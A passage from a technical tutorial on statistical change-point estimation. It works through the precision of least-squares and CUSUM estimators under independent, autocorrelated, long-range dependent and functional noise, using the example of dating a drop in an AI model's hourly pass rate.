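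The two theories agree well for the 5-point drop. Under the random walk, about 95% of estimates fall within three hours of the true date, and a half-width of 3.5 hours allows errors of up to three whole hours. Pass rates from 200 answers are also close to normally distributed. The agreement could be worse for scores from a handful of prompts, which would not be.

The example also ignores the slightly larger noise after the drop. The variance at 75% is 17% more than at 80%, so errors towards later dates are somewhat larger and more frequent than errors towards earlier ones. *The Location of the Maximum of Asymmetric Two-Sided Brownian Motion* (Stryhn, 1996) extends the limit to paths whose drift and noise differ on the two sides, and gives examples in which this version may approximate the error better than Yao's symmetric one. The correction is well under an hour for the example's 5-point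 drop, but it would matter more for a fall from 99% to 90%, where the variance rises ninefold.

### Small breaks in short records

The approximation is much less accurate when the break is small and the record short. Jiang and colleagues simulated records of 100 independent measurements with a break of 0.2 standard deviations after the 30th. In the running example, this would be a sudden fall of about 0.6 points within a four-day record of hourly scores. The least-squares estimate was 17 measurements too late on average. Its distribution was lopsided and had three peaks, whereas Yao's limit is symmetric, has one peak and implies no bias.

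A continuous-time version of the problem, with known means, explains the shape. In that version the error has exactly the distribution of the maximiser of $W(v) - |v|/2$, with $v$ restricted to between $-\theta n\delta^2/\sigma^2$ and $(1-\theta)n\delta^2/\sigma^2$ because the date cannot lie outside the record. In the simulated case those limits are −1.2 and 2.8. Yao's distribution extends to about 11 on each side of zero, so the ends of the record cut off most of that range. The record extends further after the change than before it, so the estimate is late on average. For a 5-point drop after 300 of 500 hourly scores, the limits are about −940 and 625, and the ends have practically no effect.

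An operator can spot the problem from the interval. In the simulated case, $11\sigma^2/\delta^2$ is 275 measurements, almost three times the length of the record. The energy of that break is 0.92, below the detection threshold of about 1.75 for 100 measurements, so a test would usually have missed the change. Jiang and colleagues propose a simulation-based correction that removes much of the bias but increases the variance.

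### Recent changes

Operators often look into a drop soon after it happens, and the record then contains many scores from before the change and few from after it. This affects the plain CUSUM much more than least squares. In the limit theorem that Aue and colleagues prove for the plain CUSUM with a shrinking break, the unequal slopes of the noise-free curve reappear. For scalar measurements, $\delta^2(\hat k - k^*)/\sigma^2$ tends to the maximiser of

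$$\begin{cases} W(v) - (1-\theta)\,|v|, & v < 0,\\ W(v) - \theta\, v, & v \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

When the change lies in the middle of the record, both slopes are 1/2 and the limit is the same as for least squares. At $\theta = 0.9$, the slope before the change is only 0.1, one fifth as steep. Brownian noise grows with the square root of distance, so this slope takes 25 times the distance to outweigh it, and errors towards earlier dates spread over a scale 25 times larger. In the limit, the estimate is too early with probability $\theta$, here 90%.

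Suppose the 5-point drop came after 450 of 500 hourly scores. According to the limit, one in 40 plain CUSUM dates would be at least 95 hours too early, which could lead an investigator to blame an update from four days before the real one. For least squares, whose two slopes stay equal, the corresponding figure is 3.5 hours.

With even fewer scores after the drop, the plain CUSUM may fail to locate the change at all. Twelve hours after the drop, in a record of 500 scores, the noise-free running sum peaks at 59 points, while noise alone gives the sum a standard deviation of 32 points in the middle of the record, so the highest point could be almost anywhere. The least-squares date is the better choice for recent changes of this size, because the energy of the break is still 6, about three times the detection threshold. Least squares is known to give false dates close to the ends of a record,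 but that risk is smaller when the break is this clear.

### Could another estimator do better?

No estimator can reduce the error in the date below the order of $\sigma^2/\delta^2$ measurements. Suppose the change could have happened at either of two dates, $m$ measurements apart, with the same score distributions before and after it in both cases. Only the $m$ scores between the two dates can help distinguish them, because all the other scores have the same distribution in either case. If $m\delta^2/\sigma^2$ is small, those $m$ scores also have much the same distribution in both cases, so any rule that is usually right in one case must often be wrong in the other.

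*A review on minimax rates in change point detection and localisation* (Yu, 2020) states this as a minimax bound, a lower limit on the worst-case error of any estimator. For breaks that are small compared with the noise, the worst-case mean error is at least about $0.07\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$, where $\sigma$ is a closely related measure of the size of the noise. The mean error in Yao's limit is $3\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$, more than 40 times as large. This gap does not show that a much better estimator exists, because the proof is designed to give the right order and leaves the constant quite loose.

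Verzelen and colleagues prove a sharper version that also covers the probability of large errors. For normal noise with $\sigma = 1$, and even if the analyst knows both means, every estimator has some change point for which

$$P\bigl(|\hat k - k^*| \ge 2/\delta^2 + x\bigr) \;\ge\; c\,e^{-c' x\delta^2}$$

over a wide range of $x$, where $c$ and $c'$ are positive constants. The probability of a large error can therefore fall exponentially with its size, but no faster.

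They also show that least squares, with a small penalty that depends on the candidate's position, reaches this limit up to constants. If the energy is somewhat above the detection threshold, the error is at most $C\max(1,x)/\delta^2$ with probability at least $1 - 32e^{-x}$, for $x$ up to a limit that grows with the energy. The result holds for finite records above a certain length and does not require the break to shrink or the noise to be normal, but the noise must be independent, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For 95% confidence, $x$ has to be about 6.5. The theorem confirms that the error scales as $\sigma^2/\delta^2$, but it can't be used to calculate a bound in hours because it does not specify $C$.

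For a single change, the error bound at a fixed confidence level of 95% does not need to grow with the length of the record, $n$. Some guarantees nevertheless contain an extra factor of $\log n$. For example, the results that Yu reviews for records with several changes bound the error by a constant times $\sigma^2\log(n)/\delta^2$. These results also require the probability that the bound fails to shrink like a power of $1/n$. When the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, meeting that requirement means allowing for errors $\log n$ times larger.

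## What does serial dependence change, and what does it leave alone?

The interval of $11\sigma^2/\delta^2$ on each side of the estimated date assumes that the noise in one hour's score is unrelated to the noise in the next, which may well be false on shared servers. Correlated noise does not change the rate, so for a break of fixed size, the error in the date still does not grow with the length of the record, but it can be several times larger.

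The standard example is first-order autoregressive noise, or AR(1):

$$\varepsilon_i = \rho\,\varepsilon_{i-1} + u_i, \qquad |\rho| < 1.$$

Each hour's noise is $\rho$ times the previous hour's noise plus an independent shock $u_i$. The correlation between scores $h$ hours apart is $\rho^h$. At $\rho = 0.8$, the correlation is 0.8 after one hour, 0.33 after five and 0.005 after a day. The noise has marginal variance $\sigma^2$ if the shocks have variance $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$.

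With correlated noise too, a candidate date $m$ hours from the true one fits better only if the noise in the misplaced scores outweighs the loss of fit. The question is therefore how much the sum of $m$ consecutive noise terms varies:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\varepsilon_i\Bigr) = \sigma^2\Bigl(m + 2\sum_{h=1}^{m-1}(m-h)\rho^h\Bigr).$$

Dividing by $m$ and letting $m$ grow gives the long-run variance,

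$$\omega^2 = \sigma^2\,(1 + 2\rho + 2\rho^2 + \dots) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For other kinds of noise, $\omega^2$ is $\sigma^2$ plus twice the sum of the autocovariances at all positive gaps. In the AR(1) case, $\omega^2$ is $3\sigma^2$ at $\rho = 0.5$ and $9\sigma^2$ at $\rho = 0.8$. At $\rho = -0.5$ it is $\sigma^2/3$, because a high score tends to be followed by a low one and the two partly cancel.

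### How quickly the dependence must fade

Theorems about dependent data need a condition that makes $\omega^2$ finite and lets long sums behave like Brownian motion. Several such conditions are in use, and they cover different classes of processes.

To define strong mixing, let $A$ be any event that depends only on the noise up to time $t$, and $B$ any event that depends only on the noise from time $t+r$ onwards. The mixing coefficient $\alpha(r)$ is the largest possible value of $|P(A\cap B) - P(A)P(B)|$. It is zero for independent data, and the noise is strongly mixing if $\alpha(r)$ tends to zero as the gap $r$ grows. A stricter condition, $\beta$-mixing, is based on how far knowing the noise on one side of the gap can shift the probabilities of events on the other. Gerstenberger (2017) warns in *Robust Estimation of Change-Point Location* that autoregressive processes may not be $\beta$-mixing.

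Some AR(1) processes do not satisfy even strong mixing. One example has $\rho = 1/2$ and shocks that are 0 or 1 with equal probability (subtracting a constant would make the mean zero). The binary digits of the current noise value then list every past shock in order. Knowing that value exactly therefore reveals the shock at any earlier time, so $\alpha(r)$ stays at 1/4, its largest possible value, for every $r$. Long sums of this noise still behave just as they do for normal shocks.

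Hörmann and Kokoszka (2010), in *Weakly dependent functional data*, use a condition that AR(1) noise meets without any smoothness in the distribution of the shocks. It has the awkward name $L^p$-$m$-approximability. The noise must be a function of independent shocks, $\varepsilon_i = f(u_i, u_{i-1}, \dots)$, which Hörmann and Kokoszka say holds for all time-series models used in practice. Now build a copy $\varepsilon_i^{(m)}$ that keeps the $m$ most recent shocks and replaces all the older ones with fresh independent draws. If the distant past matters little, the copy is close to the original. In the form that *Identification-Robust Testing in Endogenous Functional Linear Regression with Weak or Irrelevant Auxiliary* (2026) gives, the requirement is

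$$\bigl(E|\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_i^{(m)}|^q\bigr)^{1/q} = O(m^{-a}) \quad \text{for some } a > 1 \text{ and some } q \text{ slightly above } p.$$

For AR(1) noise the difference is $\rho^m$ times the difference between two independent noise values, so its root-mean-square size is $\sqrt2\,\sigma|\rho|^m$. With the running example's $\sigma$ of 2.8 percentage points and $\rho = 0.8$, that is 4 points times $0.8^m$: 0.4 points when the copy keeps ten hours of shocks and 0.02 when it keeps a day. This is far faster than the condition demands. (For curves, the same definition applies with a norm in place of the absolute value.)

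In *Change point inference in high-dimensional regression models under temporal dependence*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use Wu's 2005 physical dependence measure, which they define as the size of the change in $\varepsilon_i$ when an independent copy replaces the shock from $r$ steps earlier. They require the sum of these sizes over all gaps beyond $m$ to shrink towards zero as $m$ grows. In the example, the effect of one shock after $r$ steps is 2.4 points times $0.8^r$, and the effects at all gaps add up to 12 points. Xu and colleagues favour this measure because it is easy to compute even for nonlinear processes, whereas mixing coefficients often are not.

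*High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* proves its results under any one of three assumptions: fast strong mixing, fast-fading physical dependence, or $m$-dependence, which means that measurements more than $m$ steps apart are independent. AR(1) noise with normal shocks satisfies the first two but is not $m$-dependent, because its correlation never reaches zero.

### The same rate with a larger constant

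Bai settled the effect of weak dependence on the least-squares date for linear processes, in which the noise is a weighted sum of past shocks, $\varepsilon_i = \sum_{j\ge0} a_j u_{i-j}$, with $\sum_j j|a_j|$ finite. AR(1) noise is the case $a_j = \rho^j$. The error in the date is still $O_p(1/\delta^2)$. When the break shrinks, it has the same limit as for independent data, with $\omega^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$, where

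$$\omega^2 = \Bigl(\sum_{j\ge0} a_j\Bigr)^2 \operatorname{Var}(u_i).$$

For AR(1) noise the weights add up to $1/(1-\rho)$ and the shocks have variance $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, which gives the $\omega^2$ derived above.

The proof works because a sum of correlated noise is almost a sum of independent shocks. For AR(1) noise,

$$\sum_{i=k^*+1}^{k^*+m}\varepsilon_i = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\sum_{i=k^*+1}^{k^*+m}u_i \;+\; \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\bigl(\varepsilon_{k^*} - \varepsilon_{k^*+m}\bigr).$$

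The first part is the independent case multiplied by a constant, so the Hájek–Rényi inequality applies to it. The second part involves only the noise at the two ends of the stretch, and its size does not grow with $m$. As the break shrinks, the relevant stretches become longer and the end terms become negligible, so the dependence matters only through the factor $1/(1-\rho)$.

If the weights add up to zero, $\omega^2$ is zero and the error in the date is of a smaller order than $1/\delta^2$. An example is $\varepsilon_i = u_i - u_{i-1}$, where each shock cancels itself one step later.

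In the running example, with 200 prompts an hour and a fall from 80% to 75%, the 95% half-width is $11\,\omega^2/\delta^2$. In the next table, $\sigma^2$ stays at 0.0008 and only $\rho$ varies. The last column gives the coverage of the interval an analyst would report if they treated the scores as independent.

| $\rho$ | $\omega^2/\sigma^2$ | Half-width $11\omega^2/\delta^2$ | Coverage of $\hat k \pm 3.5$ hours |
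|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 1.2 hours | 99.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 3.5 hours | 95% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10.6 hours | 74% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 32 hours | 45% |

The coverage figures come from Yao's distribution function $G$. A half-width of 3.5 hours is $11\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$, which in units of $\omega^2/\delta^2$ is $11/3 = 3.67$ at $\rho = 0.5$ and $11/9 = 1.22$ at $\rho = 0.8$. At these values $G$ equals 0.870 and 0.723, so the coverage, $2G - 1$, is 0.74 and 0.45. An interval that should miss the true date one time in 20 thus misses it about one time in four at $\rho = 0.5$ and more than half the time at $\rho = 0.8$.

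If $\rho$ is 0.5, the interval for an estimate of 9:00 runs until the evening, so the company with edits at 9:00 and 15:00 can no longer rule out the later one. Sending more prompts each hour would reduce the sampling noise, but not any noise that all the prompts in an hour share.

Running the script more often would also help very little. Suppose the noise has a correlation of 0.5 at a gap of one hour, and each score has the same variance however close together the runs are. At a gap of five minutes, the correlation is $0.5^{1/12} = 0.944$, and $\omega^2$ is about 35 times $\sigma^2$. The half-width rises from 10.6 measurements to 122, but the time it covers only falls from 10.6 hours to 10.2. With independent noise, running the script twelve times as often would have cut the half-width to 18 minutes.

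Simulations show both the stable rate and the larger errors. Bai generated records of 100 scores with a break in the middle, and the estimated dates spread out steadily as $\rho$ rose from −0.8 to 0.8. The pattern was clear even with only 100 records per setting. Gerstenberger ran 10,000 records per setting for the plain CUSUM with AR(1) noise at $\rho = 0.4$. For a break of one standard deviation of the shocks, halfway through the record, the standard deviation of $\hat k/n$ was 0.09 for 100 measurements, 0.05 for 200 and 0.02 for 500. Multiplied by $n$, these are 9, 10 and 10 measurements, so the error hardly changed as the record became five times as long.

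The limit formula predicts a somewhat larger spread than that simulation produced. Multiplying the standard deviation of Yao's limit, $\sqrt{26}$ or about 5.1, by $\omega^2/\delta^2$, which is 2.8 here, gives about 14 measurements. The break in the simulation was fairly large, so most errors covered only a few measurements, and over such short stretches the summed noise varies less than its long-run variance implies. This also affects the table. At $\rho = 0.8$, the sum of three consecutive noise terms has a variance of $7.5\sigma^2$, while $3\omega^2$ is $27\sigma^2$. The 3.5-hour interval for a 5-point drop therefore probably has somewhat better coverage than the table's 45%, though still far below 95%.

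### Changes that never happened

Positive correlation can also make an unchanged record appear to contain a change. An analyst who uses $\sigma$ instead of $\omega$ in the maximum-CUSUM test inflates the statistic by a factor of $\omega/\sigma$, which is 1.7 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 3 at $\rho = 0.8$. At a nominal 5% level, the test would then report a change in 57% of long unchanged records at $\rho = 0.5$ and in 99% at $\rho = 0.8$, based on the distribution of the maximum of a Brownian bridge. The location estimator would date each of these false changes, with an interval that looks as precise as any other.

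Dividing by the correct $\omega$ restores the 5% error rate, but small changes are then harder to find. Enikeeva, Munk and colleagues (2019), in *Bump detection in the presence of dependency*, work out how much harder for a bump, a temporary shift that later ends. They assume normal noise with known autocovariances and a bump of known length that covers a small share $\lambda$ of the record. In long records, the smallest bump that any test can reliably find has height

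$$|\delta| \approx \omega\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\lambda)}{n\lambda}}.$$

Here too, dependence matters only through the long-run variance. For a day-long dip in 500 hourly scores, the formula gives a smallest detectable depth of 1.4 percentage points if the noise is independent and 4.3 points if $\rho = 0.8$. Enikeeva and colleagues calculate that detecting a bump of given height and relative length takes about six times as many measurements at $\rho = 0.7$ as with independent noise, and about 31 times as many as at $\rho = -0.7$. In simulations, thresholds based on the large-sample theory already worked well for records of 829 measurements.

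Dependence makes detection harder when $\omega^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$ and easier when $\omega^2$ is smaller. Correlations at different time gaps can also offset each other. Enikeeva and colleagues give an example in which each value equals half the previous one, minus half the one before that, plus a shock. Its long-run variance equals the variance of the shocks, so a bump is as hard to find as it would be in the shocks alone.

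A real break is just as easily mistaken for serial dependence, because it tends to put neighbouring scores on the same side of the overall mean, which makes them look correlated. Bai measured the effect with the Akaike criterion, a standard rule for choosing how many past values an autoregressive model should include. For 500 independent noise values the correct number is zero, and the criterion gave 1.1 on average. With a shift of one standard deviation halfway through the record, it gave 8.8, out of a permitted maximum of 10. Subtracting the estimated mean of each segment before applying the criterion almost removed the problem. An analyst who estimates $\omega^2$ has to take the same precaution.

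### Correlation that fades very slowly

In some series, correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite, which statisticians call long-range dependence. If the correlation between scores $m$ hours apart falls off like $m^{-\eta}$, with a decay exponent $\eta$ below 1, then $\omega^2$ is infinite and none of the formulas that contain it apply. The average of $n$ such scores has a standard deviation of order $n^{-\eta/2}$, so at $\eta = 0.4$, halving the standard deviation takes 32 times as much data instead of the usual four times.

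For a shift in the mean, the estimated relative position of the change, $\hat k/n$, has an error of order $1/n$ under both short-range and long-range dependence. Ben Hariz and Wylie (2005) showed this in *Rates of convergence for the change-point estimator for long-range dependent sequences*. Kokoszka and Leipus (1998), in *Change-point in the mean of dependent observations*, had already proved that CUSUM-type estimators converge under weak assumptions about the dependence, but the rate they obtained gets worse as the dependence becomes stronger.

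Ben Hariz and colleagues extended the result to the whole family of weighted estimators with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, including those that compare entire distributions. Their main condition is that for every function $f$ the estimator uses,

$$\bigl|\operatorname{corr}\bigl(f(X_i), f(X_{i+m})\bigr)\bigr| \le C\,m^{-\eta} \quad \text{for some } \eta > 0.$$

(They write $\rho$ for this exponent, which is unrelated to the AR(1) coefficient.) The distribution of a single score must be constant before the change and constant after it. The dependence need not be stationary, so scores could be more strongly correlated by day than by night. This is useful in practice because stationary dependence is very hard to verify from a record.

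Two effects of stronger dependence cancel to produce this rate. Stronger dependence makes the noise in the running sum larger, of order $n^{-\eta/2}$ relative to the length of the record instead of $n^{-1/2}$. It also makes the noise smoother, since neighbouring values move together. The position of the peak depends on how much the noise changes between the true date and a nearby candidate, so the noise may be large at both dates without moving the peak.

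To see the cancellation in symbols, consider a candidate that is a fraction $\kappa$ of the record away from the true date. The change in the noise over that distance is at most of order $n^{-\eta/2}\kappa^{1-\eta/2}$, and the noise-free curve falls by an amount proportional to $|\delta|\kappa$. The two are equal when

$$\kappa = \frac1n\,|\delta|^{-2/\eta}.$$

For a fixed break, $\kappa$ is a constant divided by $n$, whatever the value of $\eta$. The typical error is therefore $n\kappa = |\delta|^{-2/\eta}$ measurements, which does not depend on the length of the record, just as with independent noise.

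The exponent on $|\delta|$ has not dropped out. Let $b_n$ be a lower bound on the distance between the distributions before and after the change, and let it shrink as the record grows, though slowly enough for the change to remain detectable. Ben Hariz and colleagues then prove that

$$|\hat k - k^*| = O_p\bigl(b_n^{-2/\bar\eta}\bigr),$$

where $\bar\eta$ equals $\eta$ if $\eta$ is below 1 and can otherwise be any number just below 1. With weak dependence this is close to the familiar $1/\delta^2$. At $\eta = 0.4$ it is $b_n^{-5}$, so halving the break multiplies the scale of the error by 32 instead of by four. The claim that dependence leaves the rate alone is therefore true of the record length but false of the break size once the dependence is long-range. An operator who is trying to date a slight regression in a model's scores would feel the difference.

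Under strong dependence, the error also needs a longer record before it shrinks as $1/n$. Ben Hariz and colleagues simulated a change that reversed the skewness but kept the mean and variance the same, with records of 1,000 to 7,000 measurements and 10,000 sequences for each strength of dependence. They multiplied the mean absolute error in $\hat k/n$ by $n$ and checked whether the product levelled off. It did for independent, short-range and long-range dependent data, but at larger $n$ when the dependence was stronger. This happens because the corrections to the rate are smaller than the leading term only by a factor of $n^{-\eta/2}$. For 1,000 measurements, this factor is 0.03 at $\eta = 1$ and 0.25 at $\eta = 0.4$. A thousand hourly scores take six weeks to collect, so many monitoring records would be too short for the rate to be a good guide.

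### Guarantees for several changes and many measurements

Later work extends the sharp rate to harder problems. *Two-stage data segmentation permitting multiscale change points, heavy tails and dependence* (2019) first generates candidate dates by comparing averages in adjacent moving windows, then prunes them. The procedure attains the best possible localisation rate even with dependent, heavy-tailed noise, provided that the number of changes stays finite as the record grows. Xu and colleagues study changes in the coefficients of a regression with many predictors. They derive limiting distributions for fixed and shrinking breaks under physical dependence, and their error bound depends jointly on how heavy the tails are and how strong the dependence is.

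Not every recent guarantee is this sharp. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* covers records in which each measurement is a list of $p$ numbers, with $p$ growing along with $n$. For its estimator based on the squared CUSUM with $\gamma = 0$, it proves that

$$|\hat k - k^*| = O_p\Bigl(\frac{\sqrt p}{\|\delta\|^2} + \frac{\sqrt n}{\|\delta\|}\Bigr).$$

If the break size $\|\delta\|$ is fixed, the second term grows with the square root of the record length. The estimated relative position still converges to the true one, but the bound on the error in hours grows as data accumulate. The actual errors may be much smaller than this bound, but a proof of "consistent localisation under dependence" does not guarantee that they stay within a fixed number of measurements.

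### When correlation makes dating easier

Strongly correlated noise moves slowly, which makes a sudden drop easier to recognise. Least squares applied to the raw scores doesn't exploit this. Prewhitening does, by subtracting from each score the part that the previous score predicts:

$$Y_i = X_i - \rho X_{i-1}.$$

If the noise is AR(1), the noise in $Y_i$ is the independent shock $u_i$. The mean of $Y_i$ is $(1-\rho)\mu$ before the change. In the first hour after the change, the mean differs from that value by the full $\delta$, because $X_i$ has shifted and $X_{i-1}$ has not. From the second hour on, both have shifted, so the difference is only $(1-\rho)\delta$.

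At $\rho = 0.8$, the 5-point drop becomes a 5-point dip lasting one hour, after which the series stays 1 point below its old level. The shocks have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the noise in the raw scores. The first score after the change is therefore 2.9 standard deviations below the old level instead of 1.8, but each later score is only 0.6 below it.

Moving the change date by $m$ hours has the same effect on the expected scores as adding a bump of length $m$, so the exact formulas that Enikeeva and colleagues derive for bumps in autoregressive noise also apply to dating. If the analyst knows $\rho$ and both means, and the noise is normal, a likelihood comparison prefers a given date $m$ hours from the true one with probability

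$$\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{|\delta|}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2+(m-1)(1-\rho)^2}{1-\rho^2}}\Bigr).$$

The next table compares this with least squares on the raw scores for the 5-point drop.

| Error of the candidate date | Independent noise | $\rho = 0.8$, least squares | $\rho = 0.8$, prewhitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19% | 19% | 3.0% |
| 4 hours | 4% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 12 hours | 0.1% | 10% | 1.7% |
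| 24 hours | below 0.001% | 5.5% | 0.9% |

Prewhitening makes the neighbouring hour much easier to rule out than it would be with independent noise of the same variance. The sign of $\rho$ does not affect this advantage, since $(1+\rho^2)/(1-\rho^2)$ exceeds 1 whenever $\rho$ is not zero. Distant dates are harder to rule out than with independent noise, but still much easier than with ordinary least squares.

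This gain disappears for small breaks. A 1-point drop would make the first prewhitened score stand out by only 0.6 standard deviations, so the evidence would have to come from the many scores after it. Each of those adds $\delta^2/\omega^2$ to the squared signal-to-noise ratio, so the error again depends on the long-run variance. Bai's limit for least squares therefore agrees with Picard's earlier result for maximum likelihood with normal autoregressive noise. The gain also requires the analyst to include the one-hour dip in the fitted model. A plain CUSUM on the prewhitened scores tests for a lasting shift of $(1-\rho)\delta$ in noise of variance $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, and the ratio of that variance to the squared shift is again $\omega^2/\delta^2$.

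Prewhitening needs AR(1) noise and a good estimate of $\rho$. An unmodelled break would bias that estimate upwards. The noise in pass rates is unlikely to be exactly AR(1), because it includes sampling noise that is independent from one hour to the next. If half of $\sigma^2$ were sampling noise, even a perfect forecast of the other half would leave a standard deviation of 2 points. A 5-point drop would then be at most 2.5 standard deviations in its first hour, however strongly the rest of the noise was correlated.

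## How does the estimator work when each measurement is a curve or a distribution?

An hourly pass rate reduces 200 answers to one number, and some changes in the model's behaviour don't affect that number. Suppose half of the 200 prompts in the running example come with a short document and half with a long one, and the model passes 80% of each. An update then raises the pass rate on short documents to 85% and lowers it on long ones to 75%. The overall rate stays at 80%, so its running sum has no peak at the change, however long the script runs. A curve of accuracy against context length would show the change.

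Several other measurements of a model are naturally curves. Accuracy can be a function of task difficulty. A calibration curve gives the share of answers that are correct at each level of confidence the model states. The scores that a judge (a second model that grades the answers) awards in one hour form a distribution, as do the lengths of the answers. In each case the $i$-th measurement is a function $X_i(t)$, where $t$ is the context length, difficulty, confidence, score or answer length, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

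### The running sum of curves

The estimator that Aue and colleagues propose follows the same four steps as before, with functions in place of numbers. It averages all $n$ curves into $\bar X(t)$ and adds up the deviations point by point:

$$S_k(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(X_i(t) - \bar X(t)\bigr), \qquad \hat k = \text{the smallest } k \text{ that maximises } \|S_k\|.$$

The $L^2$ norm, $\|f\| = \bigl(\int_0^1 f(t)^2\,dt\bigr)^{1/2}$, replaces the absolute value. It squares the function before averaging, so a rise at one context length cannot cancel a fall at another. In the example, $\delta(t)$ is $+0.05$ for short documents and $-0.05$ for long ones, which gives $\|\delta\| = 0.05$. A fall of $0.05$ at every length has the same norm.

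Without noise, $\|S_k\|$ rises by $(1-\theta)\|\delta\|$ per measurement up to $k^*$ and then falls by $\theta\|\delta\|$, just as $|S_k|$ does for single scores. The test that comes before the dating is less convenient. Its statistic, $\max_k\|S_k\|^2/n$, has no universal threshold like 1.36, because its distribution without a change is that of

$$\sup_{0\le x\le1}\;\sum_{\ell\ge1}\lambda_\ell\,B_\ell^2(x),$$

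where the $B_\ell$ are independent Brownian bridges and $\lambda_\ell$ is the long-run variance of the curves in their $\ell$-th main direction of variation. Aue and colleagues estimate the $\lambda_\ell$ from the record and simulate the threshold. The position of a false date in an unchanged record depends on the $\lambda_\ell$ too, whereas for single scores it involved no unknown quantities.

### Which noise affects the date

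For a break of fixed size and weakly dependent noise, Theorem 2.3 of the same paper gives the limit of the error. As $n$ grows, $\hat k - k^*$ tends in distribution to the position $m$ at which the following random walk is highest:

$$P(m) = \begin{cases} -(1-\theta)\,\|\delta\|^2\,|m| + \langle\delta, E_m\rangle, & m<0,\\ -\theta\,\|\delta\|^2\,m + \langle\delta, E_m\rangle, & m\ge0. \end{cases}$$

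Here $E_m$ is the sum of the noise curves between the true date and the candidate, and $\langle f,g\rangle = \int_0^1 f(t)g(t)\,dt$ is the inner product. The record length does not appear, so the error stays bounded for curves as it does for numbers.

Theorem 2.4 covers a shrinking break, with $\|\delta\|\to0$ but $n\|\delta\|^2\to\infty$. The scaled error $\|\delta\|^2(\hat k - k^*)/\omega^2$ then has the same limit as for a plain CUSUM of single scores, with slopes $1-\theta$ before the change and $\theta$ after it, but the long-run variance is now

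$$\omega^2 = \iint C(t,t')\,\frac{\delta(t)\,\delta(t')}{\|\delta\|^2}\,dt\,dt'.$$

Strictly, $\omega^2$ is the limit of this integral as the break shrinks. The function $C(t,t')$ is the long-run covariance of the noise, which is the covariance between the noise at $t$ in one curve and the noise at $t'$ in another, summed over all time gaps between the two curves.

The double integral is the long-run variance of a single number, $\langle X_i,\delta\rangle/\|\delta\|$, which measures how far the $i$-th curve extends in the direction of the break. Its mean shifts by $\|\delta\|$ at the change. In the limit, the curve estimator is therefore as accurate as a plain CUSUM applied to this number, which could be computed only if the shape of the break were known in advance.

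Noise in directions other than $\delta$ has a negligible effect on the estimated date when $n$ is large. Near the change, $S_k$ is a multiple of $\delta$ of order $n$ plus a noise curve $N_k$ of order $\sqrt n$. Its squared norm therefore contains a term in $\|\delta\|^2$, a cross term in $\langle\delta,N_k\rangle$ and the term $\|N_k\|^2$. If the candidate date moves by a few measurements, the cross term, which contains only the noise along $\delta$, changes by order $n$, while $\|N_k\|^2$ changes by only order $\sqrt n$.

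In the extreme case where the break is orthogonal to all the noise, the random part of $P(m)$ vanishes and the estimate is exactly right in the limit. More generally, Aue and colleagues point out that breaks away from the main directions of variation are easier to date than equally large breaks along them.

### Equal breaks with unequal errors

Suppose the noise in the two-document example has two sources. Sampling noise affects the two halves of the prompt set independently. With 100 prompts in each half, its variance is 0.0016 per half. Server load adds noise that both halves share, with variance 0.0004 and AR(1) correlation 0.8, so its long-run variance is nine times as large, 0.0036.

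The level of the curve, which is the average of the two halves, then has long-run variance $0.0008 + 0.0036 = 0.0044$. The tilt, which is half the difference between them, has a long-run variance of only 0.0008 because the shared noise cancels. The next table applies the 95% half-width, $11\,\omega^2/\|\delta\|^2$, to three breaks, each halfway through a long record.

| Change in pass rate | $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ | $\omega^2$ | Half-width from the curves | Half-width from the overall rate |
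|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves fall 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.0044 | 19 hours | 19 hours |
| Short documents rise 5, long ones fall 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 3.5 hours | change invisible |
| Only long documents fall, by 5 | 0.00125 | 0.0026 | 23 hours | 77 hours |

The first two breaks have the same norm, but the half-width for the first is more than five times as large. Server load has almost no effect on the dating of the tilt. In the third row, the overall rate falls by only 2.5 points and carries all the shared noise, so it dates the change much less precisely than the curves do. A CUSUM of the long-document scores alone would match the 23 hours, but the operator would have to know beforehand which half to watch.

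### Reducing the curves to components first

Earlier methods turned each curve into a few numbers before looking for a change. Functional principal component analysis finds the directions in which the observed curves vary most, $\hat\psi_1,\hat\psi_2,\dots$, with variances $\hat\tau_1\ge\hat\tau_2\ge\dots$, and keeps the first $d$. The date is then the $k$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}\frac{\langle S_k,\hat\psi_\ell\rangle^2}{\hat\tau_\ell}.$$

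Berkes and co-authors (2009) developed the test for independent curves, and Aue and co-authors (2009) derived the limiting distribution of the estimated date. Aston and Kirch (2012) extended both testing and dating to weakly dependent curves. *Weakly dependent functional data* also tests for a change using component scores.

This approach fails if the break lies outside the directions the analyst keeps. Let $K_0$ be the covariance of the noise within one curve. The observed curves vary partly because of the break itself, which adds a second term, so in a long record their covariance tends to

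$$K_0(t,t') + \delta(t)\,\delta(t')\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

Aue and colleagues take the simplest case, in which all the noise lies in a single direction orthogonal to $\delta$ and has variance $\alpha$. The first component then misses the break entirely if and only if

$$\alpha > \theta(1-\theta)\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

An analyst who keeps only that component has no consistent test or date, and collecting more data does not help.

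In the two-document example there is also some noise along the tilt, so the condition compares the total variance of the level with that of the tilt. The level has variance $0.0008+0.0004 = 0.0012$ within an hour. The tilt has variance $0.0008 + 0.0025\,\theta(1-\theta)$ when the break is a pure tilt. The level's variance is larger if $\theta(1-\theta)$ is below 0.16, which happens when the change comes in the first or last fifth of the record. With one component, the estimator would therefore date a tilt in the middle of the record but miss the same tilt if it were recent.

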